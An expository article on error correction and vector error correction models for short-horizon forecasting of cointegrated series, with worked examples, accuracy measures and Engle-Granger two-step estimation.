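# Error correction models for short-horizon forecasting of trending, co-moving series

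## Trending series, co-movement and simple extrapolation

An error correction model (ECM) is a regression equation for forecasting a series that has a long-run relation with other series. It predicts the next change in the series from recent changes and from the equilibrium gap, which is the difference between the series and the value the long-run relation implies. In the textbook case, household consumption and income both grow over decades and stay roughly in proportion, so when consumption is high relative to income, the ECM forecasts slower consumption growth. Economists developed the method in work on wages, prices and consumption in the 1960s and 1970s, and it has since spread to other fields. Medeiros, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers*, used it to forecast a country's Covid-19 cases from earlier counts in countries the virus had reached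 first.

The benchmark for an error correction model is simple extrapolation, which forecasts a series from its own past alone. Extrapolation takes almost no effort and is often hard to beat. An error correction model can beat it only if the series really do move together, and trending series can easily appear to move together when they don't.

### Stationary series, unit-root series and differencing

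A stationary series has statistical properties that stay constant over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* lists properties such as the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation, which is the correlation of the series with its own past values. Price levels, national income and cumulative case counts are not stationary, because they trend.

They can trend in two ways. A deterministic trend is a fixed function of time, such as a straight line, with stationary noise around it. A shock pushes the series off the line and then fades. A stochastic trend is a running total of past shocks, and no line exists for the series to return to. The simplest example is the random walk,

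yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where the eₜ are independent shocks with mean zero and variance σ². Starting from zero, the value after t periods is the sum of t shocks, so its variance is tσ² and grows without limit. If the shocks have a non-zero mean μ, the series gains μ per period on average and becomes a random walk with drift.

It is hard to tell by eye whether a trend is deterministic or stochastic. A random walk can rise or fall for long stretches and look deterministic, as Utrecht University's *Random walk* illustrates with simulated paths, even though its next turn is random. A forecaster who fits a line to such a stretch and extends it is extrapolating a pattern that arose by chance.

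The random walk is an example of a unit-root, or I(1), series, whose level wanders without a fixed mean but whose changes are stationary. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, distinguish these from stationary, or I(0), series. A shock has a temporary effect on an I(0) series but a permanent effect on an I(1) series. An I(0) series also crosses its mean at finite expected intervals, whereas the expected time between crossings is infinite for an I(1) series.

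Differencing means replacing the level yₜ with the change Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁, and it turns an I(1) series into a stationary one. Where growth is proportional, forecasters usually take logarithms first. Consider five daily totals of an epidemic:

- Cumulative cases: 100, 120, 138, 152, 175
- Changes: 20, 18, 14, 23
- Logarithms: 4.605, 4.787, 4.927, 5.024, 5.165
- Changes in logarithms: 0.182, 0.140, 0.097, 0.141

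The last row is close to the daily growth rates of 20, 15, 10 and 15 per cent. Under steady exponential growth, the changes in cases would keep getting larger, while the changes in logarithms would stay roughly constant. Medeiros and colleagues take logarithms of their case counts because this makes an exponential trend linear.

### Spurious regression

The natural way to check whether two series are related is to regress one on the other. The usual 5 per cent test indicates a relation when the estimated coefficient differs from zero by more than about twice its standard error. When the observations are independent and the series are unrelated, the test wrongly indicates a relation one time in twenty.

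In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated two independent random walks of 50 observations each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. Although the series were unrelated, a significance test on the coefficient indicated a relation in 76 runs. The coefficient averaged 4.5 standard errors in absolute size, compared with about 0.8 in theory, and they calculated that the threshold for significance would have to be 11.2 rather than 2 to give the intended error rate. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, an overall test indicated a relation in 96 runs, and the regression appeared to explain 59 per cent of the variance on average. When they ran the same regressions on changes in the series, the false findings fell to 8 runs with one explanatory variable and 6 with five.

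The usual standard error is misleading because its formula treats the regression errors as independent draws. If y is a random walk unrelated to x, the errors are themselves a random walk. Fifty such observations hold far less information than fifty independent ones, so the formula makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. A longer sample does not help. Castle and Hendry, in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, report that with 1,000 observations and a stricter 1 per cent test, false findings of a relationship reach 90 per cent. They trace the puzzle to the statistician Udny Yule, who simulated random walks by hand in 1926 to explain "nonsense correlations" such as that between church marriages and mortality.

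Granger and Newbold thought economists were ignoring a warning sign, a low Durbin–Watson statistic. The statistic is near 2 when successive residuals are uncorrelated and near 0 when each closely resembles the last. In the one-variable regressions it averaged 0.32 for levels and 2.00 for changes. They also cited a real example, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure for 1947–1962. The corrected R², the share of variance accounted for after adjusting for the number of variables, was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

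They advised differencing any series that looks highly autocorrelated, at least until a better method was found. They did not consider this a cure-all, and suggested building models in both levels and changes and comparing the two.

### Cointegration

Differencing removes information about where the levels of the series stand relative to each other, and sometimes that information matters. Econlib's biography *Clive W. J. Granger* describes a drunk walking at random down a street with a sober friend following at a safe distance. Seen alone, each follows a random walk, but the distance between them is stationary, so anyone who knows where the drunk is can say roughly where the friend is.

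Cointegration is the name for this property. Two I(1) series y and x are cointegrated if some constant a makes the combination

zₜ = yₜ − a·xₜ

stationary. With more than two series, the definition asks for some linear combination of all of them that is stationary. The combination of levels is the long-run relation, and z, measured from its mean, is the equilibrium gap.

A small construction shows what has to happen. Let w be a random walk, and let u and v be stationary noise. If y = 2w + u and x = w + v, both series wander, but y − 2x = u − 2v, and the random walk has cancelled. Now let y and x be independent random walks, as in Granger and Newbold's experiment. Every combination y − a·x is then another random walk, whatever the value of a. A regression in levels can give a high R² in both situations. The residuals tell them apart: under cointegration they keep returning to their mean, and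 in a spurious regression they drift. (Formal tests for cointegration examine those residuals, with critical values of their own.)

The trends may not cancel even when it is economically plausible that they would. Engle and Granger found that consumption and income are cointegrated, as are short and long interest rates, but wages and prices are not. Nominal national product was cointegrated with the M2 measure of the money stock, but not with M1, M3 or total liquid assets. Their finding for consumption may not hold elsewhere, since Castle and Hendry point to a growing divergence between British expenditure and income over 1955–2004.

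The gap z helps forecasters predict future changes in y and x. If z is stationary and currently large, it will tend to shrink, so y or x or both must move. An autoregression in changes omits this information, so an error correction model adds last period's gap to the regression.

The model is older than the theory that justifies it. Denis Sargan fitted an equation of this form to British wages and prices in 1964, and in 1978 James Davidson, David Hendry, Frank Srba and Stephen Yeo built a well-known model of British consumption around the lagged levels of spending and income. *Reinterpreting the DHSY (1978) consumption function with hindsight* disputes that result, arguing that the correction term became significant only because the equation had no intercept. Hendry recalls an earlier dispute with Clive Granger in a panel discussion published by Ericsson and Martinez (2026), in *Unit Roots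 and Cointegration*. At a conference in 1975, Hendry objected to Granger and Newbold's advice to difference the data, and said that lagged levels would deal with nonsense regressions. Granger replied that levels had no valid place in an equation for changes. He tried to prove it, but instead found the conditions under which such equations do hold. Engle and Granger's 1987 paper then showed that I(1) series are cointegrated if and only if they have an error correction form. Granger shared the 2003 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

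### The extrapolation benchmarks

Four simple extrapolations serve as benchmarks. In the formulas below, yₜ is the last observation and h is the horizon, the number of periods between that observation and the date being forecast. The right-hand column shows each method's forecast, computed from the logarithms of the five case counts above and converted back into cases.

| Benchmark | Forecast for period t + h | Forecast for the day after 175 |
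|---|---|---|
| No change | yₜ | 175.0 |
| Random walk with drift | yₜ + h(yₜ − y₁)/(t − 1) | 201.3 |
| Quadratic trend | α₀ + α₁(t + h) + α₂(t + h)² | 189.7 |
| Autoregression in changes | yₜ plus the forecast changes, each equal to φ₀ + φ₁ × the change before it | 197.4 |

The drift forecast extends the straight line that joins the first and last observations, so its slope is the average past change. *Introduction to Forecasting* contrasts it with a fitted linear trend, which runs through the middle of the data and need not pass through the latest value. The quadratic trend is also fitted to the data, but it curves, and on the five case counts it curves downward. It may give a reasonable forecast for the next day, but it peaks between the fifth and sixth day ahead and then falls, which a cumulative count cannot do.

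The autoregression in changes allows fast growth to persist for a while. Five observations are too few to estimate it, so the table uses φ₀ = 0.05 and φ₁ = 0.5 for illustration. The last log change was 0.141. The forecast for the next is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.120, and the one after that is 0.110. The forecasts eventually settle at φ₀/(1 − φ₁) = 0.10, so this method also predicts constant growth at long horizons.

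Simple extrapolations are strong benchmarks. Granger and Newbold thought that no-change forecasts would often be adequate for economic series, though by no means optimal. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) describes a trial by Schnaars on 98 annual series of consumer product sales, with forecasts up to five years ahead, in which no-change forecasts were as accurate as those from any of five other extrapolation methods. According to Castle and Hendry, the large multi-equation economic models of around 1970 forecast less accurately than autoregressions. More recently, Medeiros and colleagues adopted the quadratic trend because Coroneo and co-authors had found that it beat every competing forecast of American Covid-19 deaths up to a week ahead.

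### How forecasters measure accuracy

A model with enough coefficients can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so a fair test measures its errors on observations not used in estimation, called out-of-sample errors. The most common design for short horizons is the rolling window. Medeiros and colleagues estimate each model on 28 days of data and forecast the following 14 days. They then move the window forward by one day, dropping the oldest observation and adding a new one, and re-estimate each model. Repeating this over many months gives a long record of errors at each horizon from one day to 14. An expanding window keeps the old observations instead. A short window adapts faster when the process changes but gives noisier coefficients.

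Two averages of those errors recur. With n forecasts ŷ of outcomes y,

mean squared error (MSE) = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = (100/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / |y|.

Mean squared error (MSE) gives large misses a heavy weight. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) allows comparison between countries or products of different sizes, but it depends on the level of the series. In Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, the MSE of a random walk with drift rose from 0.89 in the estimation period to 1.02 over 20 withheld periods, while its MAPE fell from 3.9 to 2.3 per cent. Presumably the series had grown, so slightly larger errors were smaller as percentages.

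The error ratio divides a model's average error by that of a benchmark, so a value below one means the model was more accurate. If the case count after 175 turns out to be 190, the drift forecast misses by 11.3 and the no-change forecast by 15, giving a ratio of 0.75 for that day. A single extreme forecast can badly distort an average error, so it is useful to look at medians as well. In Medeiros and colleagues' results for deaths in Chile, one outlier raised the autoregression's largest MAPE to the order of a million per cent, and without it the figure was 8.25.

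Even a ratio well below one may be due to chance. The standard check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Diebold (2012) explains in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. The test uses the difference dₜ between the two forecasts' losses, such as their squared errors, on each date. If the two methods are equally accurate, dₜ has mean zero. The test statistic is the sample mean of dₜ divided by its standard error. Under equal accuracy it follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The standard error has to allow for correlation over time, because two 14-day forecasts made on successive days share 13 days of shocks and their errors will resemble each other.

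The test assumes that the loss difference is stationary, so its mean stays the same over time. Diebold also insists that the test compares forecasts, not models. He argues that a researcher who wants to know which of two models is correct does better to use the whole sample than to hold part of it back. The out-of-sample record is the right evidence for judging which method has forecast better.

A method that beats its rival in one period and loses to it in another may appear equally accurate when losses are averaged over the whole record. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, therefore average the loss differences over short moving windows and look for the largest departure from zero. They applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions of American output, inflation, unemployment and housing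 starts. The professionals beat the no-change and autoregressive forecasts mainly in recessions, and were about as accurate as those forecasts in calmer times.

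## How an error correction equation produces a forecast

An error correction equation is an ordinary regression in levels with its terms rearranged. Suppose that y depends on its own previous value and on the current and previous values of x:

yₜ = c + b₀xₜ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides turns the left-hand side into a change. Adding and subtracting b₀xₜ₋₁ on the right does the same for x:

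Δyₜ = c + b₀Δxₜ + (b₀ + b₁)xₜ₋₁ + (ρ − 1)yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

As long as ρ is not exactly 1, the two lagged levels combine into a single term:

Δyₜ = c + b₀Δxₜ + γ(yₜ₋₁ − a·xₜ₋₁) + eₜ,

where γ = ρ − 1 and a = (b₀ + b₁)/(1 − ρ). The bracket is last period's gap.

The two versions have the same fitted values and the same errors. Banerjee, Galbraith and Dolado (1990) show that the error correction form belongs to a class of transformations that all give numerically equal estimates of the long-run effect of x. Its advantage is that it is easier to read. Take the levels regression yₜ = 0.01 + 0.5xₜ − 0.3xₜ₋₁ + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + eₜ. The −0.3 looks as if a higher x might eventually lower y. Rearranged, the same regression is

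Δyₜ = 0.01 + 0.5Δxₜ − 0.2(yₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁) + eₜ,

and it is now clear that y follows x one for one in the long run.

### What the coefficients mean

Let y and x be logarithms, so a change of 0.01 is about 1 per cent. The short-run coefficient b₀ = 0.5 means a 1 per cent rise in x raises y by half a per cent in the same period. The long-run slope a = 1 means y eventually rises by the full 1 per cent. After the first period y is still half a per cent too low relative to x. The gap term closes a fifth of the remaining shortfall each period, so the total rise in y goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.68 and then 0.744 per cent.

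Castle and Hendry note that the change in x and last period's gap are unlikely to be highly correlated. A regression in changes alone would therefore give roughly the same 0.5 but would not show that the long-run effect is twice as large. They also trace the equation's structure to control engineering, which Bill Phillips applied to economies in the 1950s. A controller can react to its target's movement, which corresponds to b₀Δxₜ, or to its distance from the target, which corresponds to the gap term.

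The adjustment coefficient γ has to be negative. When y is above the value that x implies, the gap is positive, and a negative γ lowers the forecast growth of y. If γ is zero, the gap has no effect and the equation reduces to a regression in changes. If γ is positive, the forecasts move away from the relation at an increasing rate. Sign conventions vary, and Engle and Granger put a minus sign in front of the term, so their γ is positive where this one is negative. They note that partial adjustment can be optimal for people who face adjustment costs or have incomplete information.

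If x grows steadily and no shocks arrive, the gap follows

zₜ = (1 + γ)zₜ₋₁,

so a share (1 + γ)ʰ of it is left after h periods. It shrinks smoothly when γ lies between −1 and 0, which is the range Castle and Hendry require. Between −2 and −1 it still shrinks, but y overshoots and the gap changes sign every period. Beyond −2 the swings get larger.

The half-life is the time the gap takes to shrink by half, ln 0.5 / ln(1 + γ). It is 13.5 periods for γ = −0.05, 6.6 for −0.1, 3.1 for −0.2 and exactly one for −0.5. A period is the interval between observations, so γ = −0.2 gives a half-life of about three days in daily data and nine months in quarterly data. Many applied equations also include lagged changes in y and x, which alter the path back to the relation and make the formula only a rough guide.

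### A worked forecast

Suppose y is currently 0.10 above x in logs, about 10 per cent too high, and x is growing by 0.02 a period. The equation above forecasts

Δy = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.

Because x rises by 0.02 while y does not change, the gap falls to 0.08. With the new gap, the equation gives growth of 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.016 = 0.004. That leaves a gap of 0.064, so the next growth forecast is 0.0072. The gap falls by a fifth each period, and the growth of y rises back towards 0.02.

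| Periods ahead | Gap at start of period | Forecast growth of y | Total growth of y | Total growth under constant drift | Total growth with the intercept left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.0040 | 0.004 | 0.040 | −0.014 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.0072 | 0.011 | 0.060 | −0.013 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0118 | 0.033 | 0.100 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.0173 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.066 |

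The constant-drift column shows the forecast if y keeps growing at its long-run average of 0.02. This forecast doesn't account for y having run ahead of x, so it ends up above the error correction forecast by the full initial gap of 0.10. In practice it would be slightly worse, because the extra growth that opened the gap would raise the estimated drift, to 0.022 in a sample of 50 changes.

The last column shows the forecasts without the intercept. The growth forecasts are too low at first but recover to 0.02, so they look correct in the long run. The level of y, however, settles 0.05 below the relation. When x grows by 0.02, the short-run term adds only 0.01 to the growth of y. Without an intercept, the other 0.01 must come from the gap term, which requires y to stay 0.05 too low (−0.2 × −0.05 = 0.01). In general, the intercept must equal (a − b₀) times the growth of x for the gap to average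 zero.

An early worry about error correction models was whether their dynamics bring y all the way to its target. Salmon examined this for particular models in 1982, according to *Growth coefficients in error correction and autoregressive distributed lag models*, a Bank of England paper. Stata's manual entry *vec intro* explains that one part of the intercept sets the average gap and the other sets the trend in the levels. A forecaster who subtracts the sample mean from the gap before using it still needs an intercept for the trend.

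The equation also makes adjustment symmetric and linear. A gap of −0.10 raises forecast growth by as much as a gap of 0.10 lowers it, and doubling the gap doubles the effect. Castle and Hendry note that Granger later relaxed the symmetry assumption, for example in work on inventories.

### What the representation theorem guarantees

I(1) series are cointegrated if and only if they have an error correction form. This result is the Granger representation theorem, from Engle and Granger's 1987 paper. The reasoning starts with the left-hand side of the equation, Δyₜ, which is stationary, so the terms on the right must add up to something stationary too. Lagged levels of I(1) series can therefore appear only in a stationary combination. If no such combination exists, their coefficients must be zero and only the changes remain.

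A model in changes alone is misspecified for cointegrated series. One lag of the gap is enough, since any set of lags can be rewritten as one lag plus changes.

The theorem does not specify the speed of adjustment or which series adjusts, so the forecaster has to find out both. The exact representation may need infinitely many lagged changes, but in practice forecasters include only a few. The theorem also assumes that the series are I(1). Stationary series can always be written in error correction form, so for them the form is not evidence of an equilibrium.

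### The vector error correction model

A vector error correction model (VECM) has one equation for each series. Watson (1994), in *Vector Autoregressions and Cointegration*, derives it from a vector autoregression (VAR), a system that regresses every series on past values of all of them. The derivation is the same subtraction as before, with matrices in place of numbers. If Yₜ is the column of N series and the VAR has p lags, the result is

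ΔYₜ = v + αβ′Yₜ₋₁ + Γ₁ΔYₜ₋₁ + … + Γₚ₋₁ΔYₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + εₜ.

Here β contains the coefficients of the long-run relation, so β′Yₜ₋₁ is last period's gap. Each series has an adjustment coefficient in α, and the matrices Γ contain the effects of past changes. N series can have up to N − 1 separate long-run relations, each with its own column in β and its own gap. With r relations, N − r stochastic trends drive all the series.

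With two series and no lagged changes, the system is

Δyₜ = c₁ + γ₁zₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Δxₜ = c₂ + γ₂zₜ₋₁ + ηₜ,

where z = y − a·x. Subtracting a times the second equation from the first gives the path of the gap:

zₜ = (c₁ − a·c₂) + (1 + γ₁ − a·γ₂)zₜ₋₁ + εₜ − a·ηₜ.

The gap is stationary only if 1 + γ₁ − a·γ₂ lies between −1 and 1. If neither series responded to the gap, γ₁ and γ₂ would both be zero, this coefficient would be 1, and the gap would be a random walk. That would contradict cointegration, so at least one series has to adjust. It follows, as Granger pointed out in 1986, that at least one of two cointegrated series must "Granger-cause" the other, meaning that its past values improve forecasts of the other.

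### The series that adjusts may not be the one being forecast

House prices in Dallas and Houston both adjust when they move away from their long-run relation. The Stata manual fits a VECM to monthly averages for 1990–2003, with log Dallas prices minus 0.868 times log Houston prices as that relation. The adjustment coefficients are −0.304 for Dallas and 0.503 for Houston, so when Dallas is too expensive relative to this relation, its prices fall and Houston's rise. The manual suggests this happens because people and businesses will move if the two markets drift too far apart. Ignoring the lagged changes, about 26 per cent of a gap remains after one month (1 − 0.304 − 0.868 × 0.503).

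Ariño and Franses (1996), in *Forecasting the Levels of Vector Autoregressive Log-Transformed Time Series*, estimated a VECM on quarterly American investment and gross national product (GNP) for 1947–1980. With the gap defined as log investment minus log GNP, the adjustment coefficient is −0.325 for investment and −0.043 for GNP. (The paper prints the gap with the opposite sign, but the levels version of its equations implies this definition.) When investment is high relative to GNP, investment growth then slows sharply. GNP growth also slows a little, which by itself would widen the gap, so all of the correction comes from investment. The gap still has some predictive value for GNP, since −0.043 is more than three standard errors from zero.

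The gap can also be useless for forecasting one of the series. *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1996) gives a theoretical example in which x is a random walk with drift and y is x plus stationary noise. The two are cointegrated, and the gap is the noise. A forecaster of y should expect the whole gap to vanish in the next period, which means γ₁ = −1. For x the coefficient is zero, so the best forecast is the last value plus drift, and observing y does not improve it.

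Cointegration alone therefore does not justify an error correction forecast. The forecaster should also check the adjustment coefficient in the equation for the series of interest. If that coefficient is close to zero, the other series is the one that adjusts, and the gap will add little to the forecast.

### Future values of x

The worked forecast assumed that x would grow by 0.02 a period, but a real forecaster does not know this growth in advance. The equation for Δyₜ contains Δxₜ, which is also unknown at the forecast date. An equation that fits the past well because it includes Δxₜ may lose much of that accuracy when the forecaster has to guess Δxₜ. Forecasters can deal with this in three ways.

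One option is to drop Δxₜ and re-estimate the equation using only past changes and the gap. In the example, x grows by 0.02 on average, so the intercept rises by 0.5 × 0.02 and the equation becomes Δyₜ = 0.02 − 0.2zₜ₋₁ plus an error. The forecasts are the same as before, but the error now includes half of any surprise in x. This equation directly forecasts one period ahead. For longer horizons, the forecaster can regress the total change in y over h periods on today's gap. In the example, the coefficient would be −0.2 for one period, −0.36 for two and −0.488 for three.

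Another is to forecast x as well, either separately or in a VECM. A separate forecast is fine if x does not respond to the gap, but it can go badly wrong if x does. Suppose Dallas prices are 0.10 above their relation with Houston. If a forecaster combines the Dallas equation with a separate drift forecast for Houston, Dallas has to close the whole gap itself and eventually falls by 0.10 relative to trend. In the VECM Houston rises to meet it, and Dallas falls by only 0.041. (This again ignores the lagged changes.)

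Forecasting x may also help less than expected when the economy changes. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, studied models with explanatory variables that forecasters predict "off-line", outside the model. Even a forecaster who knew the future values of x could suffer forecast failure if the dynamics of the equation changed. Forecast failure means that forecasts are much worse than the model's past fit would suggest. Hendry and Mizon also found that forecasting x did not reduce forecast failure, compared with leaving x out, as long as the mean of x did not shift. This result covers only forecast failure, so x may still be worth forecasting in ordinary times.

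The last option is to use a series x that leads y. If y today moves with the value of x from 14 days ago, the values of x needed to forecast y for the next 14 days are already in the data. Medeiros and colleagues do this with x taken from countries further along in the epidemic. From day 15 on, the forecaster needs a forecast of x again.

### Forecasts for several periods and their intervals

Unless the forecaster estimates a separate regression for each horizon, forecasts beyond one period are recursive:

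1. Forecast the changes in y and x for the next period.
2. Add them to the latest levels.
3. Compute the new gap from those levels.
4. Use the new gap and the forecast changes as inputs for the following period, and repeat.

Future shocks are set to zero throughout, because that is their expected value. In reality they will not be zero, and each one affects y for many periods. To construct an interval, the forecaster works out how much a shock still matters k periods after it arrives, then adds up the variances. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, write the error at horizon h as

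uₜ₊ₕ + Φ₁uₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + Φₕ₋₁uₜ₊₁,

where u is the vector of shocks and Φₖ is the effect of a shock after k periods. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the shocks, the error variance is the sum of ΦₖΣΦₖ′ from k = 0 (where Φ₀ is the identity matrix) to h − 1. With normal errors, a 95 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance.

In the worked example, let the shocks to y and to the growth of x be independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. A shock to y fades by a fifth each period. A shock to x is permanent: it raises y by half its size at once, by 0.6 of its size after one period and eventually by its full size. The forecast interval for y is therefore ±0.022 one period ahead, ±0.043 after five and ±0.059 after ten, and it keeps widening. The interval for the gap also starts at ±0.022 but never exceeds ±0.037. Christoffersen and Diebold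 show that this pattern holds generally in cointegrated systems. If the forecaster knew the future of x, for instance because x leads y, the interval for y would never exceed ±0.033.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the estimated coefficients as the true ones. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* says this is acceptable in large samples, but a correction is preferable in small ones. The intervals also assume normal errors, which may not hold. In the Stata manual's VECM of house prices in four Texas cities, tests reject normality for Austin, Houston and San Antonio but do not reject it for Dallas. *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (Smeekes and Wijler, 2019) describes interval forecasting with very many series as largely unresolved and considers only point forecasts.

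### From logarithms back to levels

An equation in logs forecasts log y, and most users want y. The obvious step is to take the exponential of the forecast. If y is 100 today, the ten-period forecast in the table becomes 100 × exp(0.111), or 111.7. Under normal errors this is the median of the possible outcomes, but it is below their mean, because the exponential function stretches high values more than low ones. An error of 0.10 upwards adds 10.5 per cent, while an error of 0.10 downwards subtracts only 9.5. To forecast the mean, the forecaster multiplies by

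exp(½σₕ²),

where σₕ² is the error variance of the log forecast at horizon h. The ends of an interval need no such correction. Taking their exponentials gives 105.3 and 118.5, and the interval still has its 95 per cent coverage.

In the example, the correction raises the forecast only from 111.71 to 111.76, so it is hardly worth making. It matters more when errors are large. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 in logs, which is plausible for a fast-moving series, the correction would raise the forecast by 4.6 per cent.

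Ariño and Franses argued for making the correction. In their forecasts of GNP and investment for the 29 quarters after 1980, the correction lowered the root mean squared error from 110.7 to 109.0 for GNP and from 66.9 to 66.3 for investment. But all 29 forecasts started from the same date, so this is weak evidence. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl repeated the exercise on the same data with many starting dates, re-estimating the model each quarter. At short horizons, the corrected forecast and the plain exponential were about equally accurate for GNP and investment. At longer horizons, the plain exponential was generally better.

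Bårdsen and Lütkepohl found much the same in 10,000 simulated samples of 100 observations, except that the correction helped slightly at short horizons when the series was a random walk. The likely reason is that the forecaster has to estimate σₕ². For a unit-root series, small errors in the coefficients build up in that estimate as the horizon grows, and the exponential then magnifies them. They therefore recommend the plain exponential in applied work.

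## Two-step estimation by least squares

The worked forecasts used given values for the long-run slope a and the adjustment coefficient γ, but a forecaster has to estimate them. The natural way to estimate a is to regress the level of y on the level of x, the same regression that produced so many false findings in Granger and Newbold's experiment. Engle and Granger showed in 1987 that this regression works well if the series are cointegrated, and they built a two-step procedure on it that uses ordinary least squares in both steps.

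### The procedure

1. Check that each series is I(1). Regress the change in the series on its previous level and a few past changes. In a stationary series a high level tends to precede a fall, so the coefficient on the level is clearly negative. In an I(1) series it is close to zero. The same regression for the changes should give a clearly negative coefficient.
2. Estimate the long-run relation. This is the first step, the regression yₜ = c + a·xₜ + zₜ. Its residual ẑₜ is the estimated equilibrium gap.
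3. Test the residual for a unit root with the regression Δẑₜ = δẑₜ₋₁ + error. A sufficiently negative t-statistic on δ indicates cointegration. This is a Dickey–Fuller test, or an augmented one if the regression also includes past changes in ẑ.
4. Estimate the error correction equation. This is the second step, a regression of Δyₜ on ẑₜ₋₁, past changes in y and x, and a constant. The coefficient on ẑₜ₋₁ is γ. If the residual test found no cointegration, the standard advice is to leave out the gap and forecast from changes alone.

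Engle and Granger applied this to quarterly American data for 1947–1981 on disposable income and consumption of nondurable goods, both per head. In the tests on levels, the t-statistics were 0.77 for consumption and −0.01 for income, far from the −2.9 or so that would indicate stationarity. For the changes they were −5.36 and −6.27. The regression of consumption on income gave a slope of 0.23 and an R² of 0.99, and the residual test gave −4.3, comfortably beyond its critical value of about −3.4. The second step gave

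ΔCₜ = 0.003 + 0.068ΔYₜ₋₁ − 0.14ẑₜ₋₁,

so consumption closes about a seventh of the gap each quarter. In the equation for income, the gap was not significant. It therefore helps to forecast consumption but probably not income, although John Campbell did find an effect on income when he used a broader measure of consumption and a narrower one of income.

### Critical values for the residual test

The residual test looks like the unit-root test on a single series, but it needs stricter critical values. Least squares chooses the slope that makes the residuals as small as possible, which also tends to make them look stationary. If the series are unrelated, the residuals still contain a random walk, but the fitting makes it harder to detect, so the ordinary critical values would indicate cointegration too often. Adding explanatory series strengthens this effect and requires even stricter critical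 values.

These values have no exact formula, so econometricians simulate them. MacKinnon (1990), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, summarised millions of simulated samples in short equations that give the value for any sample size. For two series and a constant, the 5 per cent value with T observations is approximately −3.336 − 6.11/T − 6.82/T². The table shows his 5 per cent values from more accurate simulations he added in 2010.

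| Number of series | Constant, large sample | Constant, 50 observations | Constant and trend, large sample | Constant and trend, 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.86 | −2.92 | −3.41 | −3.50 |
| 2 | −3.34 | −3.46 | −3.78 | −3.98 |
| 3 | −3.74 | −3.92 | −4.12 | −4.36 |
| 4 | −4.10 | −4.33 | −4.43 | −4.73 |

The row for one series also applies when the forecaster knows the long-run coefficients in advance, for instance because theory implies a slope of one. The forecaster can then skip the first-step estimation, compute the gap directly, and test it as an ordinary series.

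### Why the first-step slope converges so fast

With x measured from its mean, the error in the estimated slope â is

â − a = Σxₜzₜ / Σxₜ².

In an ordinary regression with stationary x, the denominator grows in proportion to the sample size T. If x and z are uncorrelated, the numerator grows like √T, so the error shrinks like 1/√T. If they are correlated, the numerator grows like T as well, and the error never disappears.

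Under cointegration, x is a random walk and its typical size grows like √T, so the denominator grows like T². The numerator grows only like T, even if x and z are correlated, because z is stationary. The error therefore shrinks like 1/T, which econometricians call superconsistency. Four times as much data cuts the error to about a quarter, whereas in an ordinary regression it would fall only to half. Any slope other than a leaves some of the random walk in the residual, which makes the residual variance very large in a long sample, so the least-squares estimate is close to a.

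Stock (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Least Squares Estimators of Cointegrating Vectors*, proved this result and applied it to Haavelmo's 1943 argument that regressing consumption on income gives the wrong slope however long the sample, because shocks to consumption also affect income. Stock showed that this bias vanishes in large samples if the two series are cointegrated.

The estimated gap differs from the true one by (a − â)xₜ. This error affects the second-step coefficients by an amount that shrinks like 1/T, while their ordinary sampling error shrinks only like 1/√T, so the sampling error dominates in a long sample. Engle and Granger proved that the second-step estimates then have the same distribution as if a were known, so their usual standard errors are valid.

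The usual t-statistics are not valid in the first step. The income coefficient in Engle and Granger's first regression had a t-statistic of 123, which means very little because the residuals are autocorrelated and the estimate's distribution is skewed rather than normal.

### Bias in small samples

Superconsistency is a large-sample property, and short-horizon forecasters often have small samples. In Stock's simulations with a true slope of one, the average estimate was 0.833 with 25 observations, 0.915 with 50 and 0.977 with 200.

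The bias comes from slow adjustment. If y follows x with a delay, y is temporarily too low after x rises, so the gap is negative, and the gap is positive after x falls. Because the level of x is the sum of its past changes, x and the gap are negatively correlated and the estimated slope is too small. The correlation is stronger when y takes longer to catch up.

Inder (1991), in *Estimating Long Run Relationships in Economics*, compared the first-step regression with a one-step method that estimates the long-run slope from the whole error correction equation. He set the long-run slope to one in his simulations. The table shows the average estimates for cases in which y depends only on the current value of x and the previous value of y.

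| Share of the gap closed each period | Observations | First-step regression | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60 per cent | 50 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| 20 per cent | 50 | 0.711 | 0.993 |
| 60 per cent | 200 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| 20 per cent | 200 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

With a slope of 0.711, the error in the estimated gap is zero when x is at its sample mean, because the first step includes a constant, and grows as x moves away from the mean. A trending x is usually far from its mean at the end of the sample, where the forecast starts. If x is 0.10 above its mean, the estimated gap is too high by 0.029. With γ = −0.2, the forecast growth of y is too low by about 0.6 percentage points per period.

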